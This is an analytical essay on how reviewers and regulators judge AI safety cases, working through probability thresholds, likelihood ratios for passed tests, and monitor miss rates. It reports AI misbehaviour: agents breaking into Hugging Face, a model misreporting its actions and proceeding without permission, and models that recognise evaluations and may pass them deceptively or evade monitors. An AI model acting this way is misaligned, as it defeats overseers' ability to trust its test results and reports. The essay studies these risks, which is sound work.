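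A scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts and plans for advanced AI, has a much looser limit. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), outside assessors in the scenario estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the worked example, this reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Both figures are illustrative judgments.

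A 40 percent risk would be unacceptable in any other industry, and it looks better here only because the alternative is 75 percent. The rule at the start of this section assumed that withholding a system removes the danger, but if competitors deploy similar systems anyway, much of the danger remains. Many organizations therefore measure marginal risk, which is how much a system changes the risk relative to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose baselines inconsistently. If each company uses its competitors' latest models as the baseline, every release may add only a little risk while the total keeps rising. A limit on marginal risk therefore needs to be paired with a limit on total risk.

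## Judging an AI safety case by each standard

Whether a reviewer should accept an AI safety case depends on how safe the system has to be and on how the reviewer combines the subclaims. In late 2026, developers usually state the required level of safety in words rather than numbers and leave the method of combining subclaims to judgment.

### What developers and researchers ask for

Early proposals came closer to setting a numerical threshold. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, though it thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably out of reach. In an influential paper that year, Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. They counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused billions of dollars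 in damage or thousands of deaths, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built on this framework. One result was a template for arguing that a model lacks the skills for dangerous cyber attacks.

Most of the work since then has been qualitative. Buhl and colleagues take "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. This condition covers the whole system, but a reviewer cannot apply it until someone decides how much risk is unacceptable.

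OpenAI took up the idea in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. One of the guidelines listed in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* is that developers should set blocking thresholds and track whether models recognize tests. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

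OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection for deployment, including sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach and monitors that watch what it does. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, and safety committees may review that judgment.

Developers also rate their models on particular dangers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity skills and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical ones. A reviewer can tell from such a rating how strong the safeguards should be, but not whether they are strong enough.

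Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a "low" rating for misalignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then settles borderline ratings by feel. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the reports participants produced with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed the next biology threshold, and Mowshowitz asks what number would have crossed it.

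Some release decisions rest on comparing a model with its predecessor. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the newer model was less honest with users about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for building safety cases from reusable parts, and its short examples contain three different standards. In one, an AI system for evaluating documents counts as acceptable because each of its four layers (policy, testing, access control and monitoring) meets its own criteria. The testing layer passes because the system succeeded on more than 95 percent of its fairness and robustness tests, and the monitoring layer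 passes because staff confirmed that the system logs incidents within 24 hours. In another example, a system is acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below its owner's limit of 0.25. In a third, a new language model counts as safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as earlier versions that people have used for over a year.

The four-layer example judges each layer separately, as some courts do with the elements of a case, and it has the same weakness. Its 95 percent figure is a success rate in tests, not confidence that the layer works. The 0.25 limit applies to the whole system, but the verdict then depends on how the developer combined everything into one score.

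| Source of the standard | Standard | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, four layers | Each layer meets its own criteria | Each part |
| Lee and colleagues, risk score | Below 0.25 | The whole system |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | "Low" | One kind of risk |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | "High" or "Critical" | Each kind of capability |
| OpenAI, moving to the next stage | "Sufficient" | All protections together |
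| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse than the model before it | Test results |

Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that authors often leave the standard vague. Many argue that a system is no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe, or how many failures would be too many.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, point out that car makers can use an international standard to work out requirements for the parts of a vehicle, but AI developers have nothing similar. A reviewer therefore has no agreed figure for a single subclaim. Feakins and colleagues don't want developers to turn safety cases into "hard standards", because they think the method works by letting people fit the argument to the system. They also warn that if a model could cause human extinction, the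 severity would seem infinite, so even a negligible probability would make the risk infinite. They prefer the British principle of making risks as low as reasonably practicable.

Their objection is convincing against fixed rules about how to argue a case, but weaker against a limit on total risk, since British nuclear regulators apply the same principle between two fixed limits. The principle itself would also fail if the loss were infinite, because no cost of further safety work could be disproportionate to an infinite loss.

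New laws mainly concern publication, reporting and audits. Tam explains in *United States* that large developers in California have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Congress has not passed any of the federal bills. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would require a risk to be "foreseeable" and near-term before a judge could halt a model. The judge would still have to decide how probable the risk must be.

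The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in UK rules for AI, the first being that acceptable harms and risk thresholds are not defined. The committee wants the government to define them, and notes that AISI is not a regulator. AISI's leaders raised the same problem in a letter to the prime minister on November 30. According to Inc. Russia, they warned that developers now decide how much risk to accept, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers stay within that level. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on risk management and other subjects.

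### Six necessary claims

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent that maintains other companies' software. The safety case depends on six claims, and a reviewer has this much confidence in each:

- **The model on sale is the one the developer tested:** 0.99
- **Nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that define it:** 0.97
- **Filters block requests for help with cyber attacks:** 0.95
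- **The agent cannot reach systems outside its assignment:** 0.95
- **The model will not try to evade its restrictions:** 0.90
- **The developer's list of dangers is complete:** 0.90

The table applies each standard at two thresholds, assuming that the claims are independent and that the agent is unsafe if any of them is false. The stricter threshold requires a probability of at least 0.9, or odds of at least 9 to 1. The other is the civil courts' threshold of 0.5, or even odds.

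| How the reviewer judges the case | Result | At a limit of 0.9 | At a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each claim separately | Lowest is 0.90 | Just passes | Passes |
| Minimum rule | 0.90 | Just passes | Passes |
| Plain average | 0.94 | Passes | Passes |
| Compare with the best single rival | 9 to 1 | Just passes | Passes |
| Product | 0.70 | Fails | Passes |
| Sum of doubts | At least 0.66 | Fails | Passes |
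| Odds against any failure | 2.4 to 1 | Fails | Passes |

At the stricter limit, the case passes four standards and fails three. When the claims are independent, three of the four standards it passes are the same test, because each standard depends only on the weakest claim, which here has a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. The product and the odds against any failure are also two ways of writing the same probability.

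The three tests that the case barely passes are also sensitive to small changes. If confidence in the list of dangers dropped from 0.90 to 0.89, the case would fail all three, although the product would drop only from 0.70 to 0.69. The case would also fail them at 0.90 if a claim had to exceed the limit rather than just reach it.

The comparison with a single rival leaves out most of the probability that at least one claim is false. That probability is 0.30, spread over 63 combinations of true and false claims. The two most probable combinations, in which only the fifth or only the sixth claim is false, have a probability of about 0.08 each.

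The case still falls short without the assumption that the claims are independent. The probability that all six are true could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.90. It reaches 0.90 only if the two weakest claims are always false together and the other four are false only when those two are. Even 0.90 is below the claims' average probability of 0.94. To narrow the range, a reviewer has to find out what the claims have in common, such as the log that all the monitors read.

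The rules of belief lead to different conclusions. Under Lin and Kelly's rule with a ratio of 10, the reviewer believes the first four claims and believes that at least one of the last two is true. With a ratio of 5, the reviewer believes all six. The reviewer also believes all six under the first version of Leitgeb's stability rule with a threshold of 0.5, because the probability that all six are true, 0.70, is greater than the combined probability of all the alternatives. Under Goodman and Salow's rule with a threshold of 0.9, the reviewer believes that the first two claims are true and that at most one of the others is false. This belief has a probability of 0.93 but does not settle whether the agent is safe. If the question is only whether all six claims are true, the reviewer suspends judgment.

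The case would easily meet a standard based on the strength of the evidence. If each of the six claims started at a probability of 0.5, the combined evidence favors their conjunction by a likelihood ratio of about 148, although the conjunction's probability is still only 0.70.

The developer might object that its protections are layered, as OpenAI's are, so one can fail without causing harm. If so, multiplying the probabilities of all the claims is the wrong calculation. Suppose the agent is safe as long as either it cannot reach other systems or it will not try to evade its restrictions. If these two layers fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, and confidence in the whole case rises to 0.82. But they are probably not independent, because a model that wants to evade its restrictions may look for gaps in the barrier around it.

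The developer can also use the product to see which claims to improve. Raising the two weakest claims to 0.99 brings the whole case to 0.85, and raising the two claims at 0.95 to 0.99 as well brings it to 0.92. The lower bound from the sum of doubts is then also 0.92, so the case passes however the claims depend on each other. A reviewer who tests each claim separately at 0.9 has no reason to ask for these improvements.

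### A court and a regulator

The safety case passes all seven standards at the civil threshold of 0.5. If its six claims were elements of a lawsuit, the plaintiff would win, and this would be the right result. In 100 such lawsuits, always finding for the plaintiff would be wrong about 30 times, and always finding for the defendant about 70 times. The two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, because in each, one side loses money that the other gains.

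If an unsafe agent does ten times as much harm as a safe one does good, a regulator should approve the agent only if the odds that it is safe exceed 10 to 1. Here they are only 2.4 to 1, so the regulator should reject the case, even though the same probabilities should be enough to win a lawsuit.

A regulator may also want to limit the total harm from everything it approves. If it receives 20 applications a year and will accept an average of one unsafe system a year, it can allow a doubt of 0.05 for each application. If it receives 100, it can allow only 0.01. The standard each developer must meet then depends on how many others apply. That would be unfair to a plaintiff, who has a right to a decision on the evidence, but a developer has no similar right to expose the public to danger, and the public bears the combined risk.

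A regulator who doubts a safety case can send it back and ask for more evidence, whereas a court usually has to decide for one party once the trial ends. Refusing approval therefore often means a delay rather than a permanent ban.

Cheng's reason for comparing accounts one at a time is somewhat persuasive in court, where people may want a single story about what happened. A regulator doesn't need a single story, because an agent that damages someone's network does them just as much harm if no single explanation of the damage was likely in advance.

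Criminal courts are more like regulators, since a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. A joint probability of 0.70 for the six claims would not meet the standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, or even the usual figures for clear and convincing evidence. The choice between testing each claim separately and testing them all together therefore matters most when a mistaken approval or conviction would do the most harm.

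### How much a passed test is worth

Likelihood ratios are more useful for judging the evidence behind a single claim. The reviewer is 90 percent confident that the model will not try to evade its restrictions, and the developer now tests this by giving the model an opportunity to do so. Suppose a safe model, one that would respect its restrictions in service, passes 98 percent of the time. An unsafe model that recognizes tests may behave well during them, so suppose it passes 70 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then

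0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4

A pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 0.90 to about 0.93 (odds of 9:1 to 12.6:1). It raises confidence that all six claims are true only from 0.70 to 0.72.

A failure would be much more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.30, or 1/15, so the odds would drop from 9:1 to 0.6:1, a probability of about 0.38. The developer can therefore use the test to find out that a model is dangerous, but not to show that it is safe.

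To make a pass more valuable, the developer has to make unsafe models fail more often:

| Safe model passes | Unsafe model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after one pass, starting at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.926 |
| 100% | 70% | 1.43 | 0.928 |
| 98% | 30% | 3.3 | 0.967 |
| 98% | 10% | 9.8 | 0.989 |

Repeating the test is no substitute for this. If an unsafe model had a fresh 70 percent chance of passing each time, ten passes would have a ratio of 1.4¹⁰, or about 29. But perhaps 70 percent of unsafe models always recognize the test and pass it, while the rest always fail. Ten passes then have a ratio of 0.98¹⁰/0.70, or about 1.2. This is lower than the 1.4 for a single pass, because a safe model sometimes fails by accident and an unsafe model that recognizes the test never does. A developer who reports a long series of passes should explain why the tests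 differ enough for each pass to add evidence.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of the episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Models seem to suspect a test much less often during real work. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that OpenAI found six models wrote down such a suspicion in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, but in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

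These figures do not give the likelihood ratio, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, investigators with access to the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to some choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reviewer cannot tell whether a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 or 9.8.

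The effect may even be the opposite. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI called this somewhat surprising, and thinks that what a model thinks a test is about may help explain it. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models.

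A developer could estimate the missing figure by training some models to misbehave and counting how many pass. The estimate would be reliable only to the extent that these models resemble one that became unsafe by accident, so a reviewer should try a range of values.

The same calculation applies to monitors. Exame reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, it missed 19 percent of the records that contained a violation. It was therefore at most 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times as likely to leave a record unflagged if the record contained no violation as if it contained one. When the monitor also read the other model's full reasoning, it missed 51 percent, which lowers the maximum ratio to about 2. OpenAI did not say how many records it used or why the monitor did worse with the full reasoning. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which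 is a reason not to treat such a monitor as an independent layer.

### Choosing between two options

Ratio standards make the most sense when rejecting every option is impossible. Suppose a power company must replace an AI system that will stop working next month, and it has two designs to choose from. Design A has a 0.70 probability of being safe, and design B has a 0.60 probability. Neither meets a threshold of 0.9, but the company has to pick one. If either design's failure would do the same harm, the company should choose A, and it can decide this without an absolute threshold.

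Comparing the safety of two model designs can also be easier than measuring the safety of one. If both models recognize tests about equally often, both scores may be too high but still show which model is safer. OpenAI found that better scores went with better behavior in real use, which supports this.

A similar argument applies when the existing situation is dangerous. Suppose a hospital's present system causes ten deaths a year. A new AI system would cause one death a year if its safety case is correct, which has a probability of 0.70, and twenty if it is not. The expected number of deaths with the new system is

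0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 20 = 6.7

A regulator who required a probability of 0.9 would keep the old system and should expect about three more deaths a year. This is a good objection to applying the same threshold to every decision.

It does not support comparing the safety claim with only its most probable rival, though. To choose between the two systems, the hospital needs the total probability that the new one is unsafe, 0.30. If it counted only the most probable way for the safety case to fail, it would use about 0.08 and underestimate the danger. The hospital also needs to consider how many deaths each outcome would cause. If the new system would cause 50 deaths a year when unsafe, the expected number rises to 15.7, and the hospital should keep the old one. The expected deaths for the two systems are equal if the new one would cause 31 deaths a year when unsafe. The power company must also consider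 the number of deaths. If a failure of A would kill 100 people and a failure of B only 50, the expected deaths are 30 for A and 20 for B, so B is the better choice even though it is less likely to be safe.

Besides deploying now or keeping the old system permanently, there is usually a third option, which is to test the new system first. Suppose the hospital's decision covers five years and cannot be reversed, and three months of testing would settle whether the new system is safe. Installing it now leads to an expected 33.5 deaths. If the hospital tests first, it can expect 2.5 deaths during those three months, while the old system is still running. It then uses whichever system is safer, which gives an expected 3.7 deaths a year and about 20 in total. A developer who presents only the first two options has left out the best one.

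Comparing each model with the one before it can block a release, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows, but it has another weakness, which is that risk can grow even when test results stay the same. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He argues that this means OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. A new model that behaves no worse than the old one can also do more harm if people rely on it for more work. If both misbehave once in 10,000 tasks, but companies give the new one ten times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many incidents.
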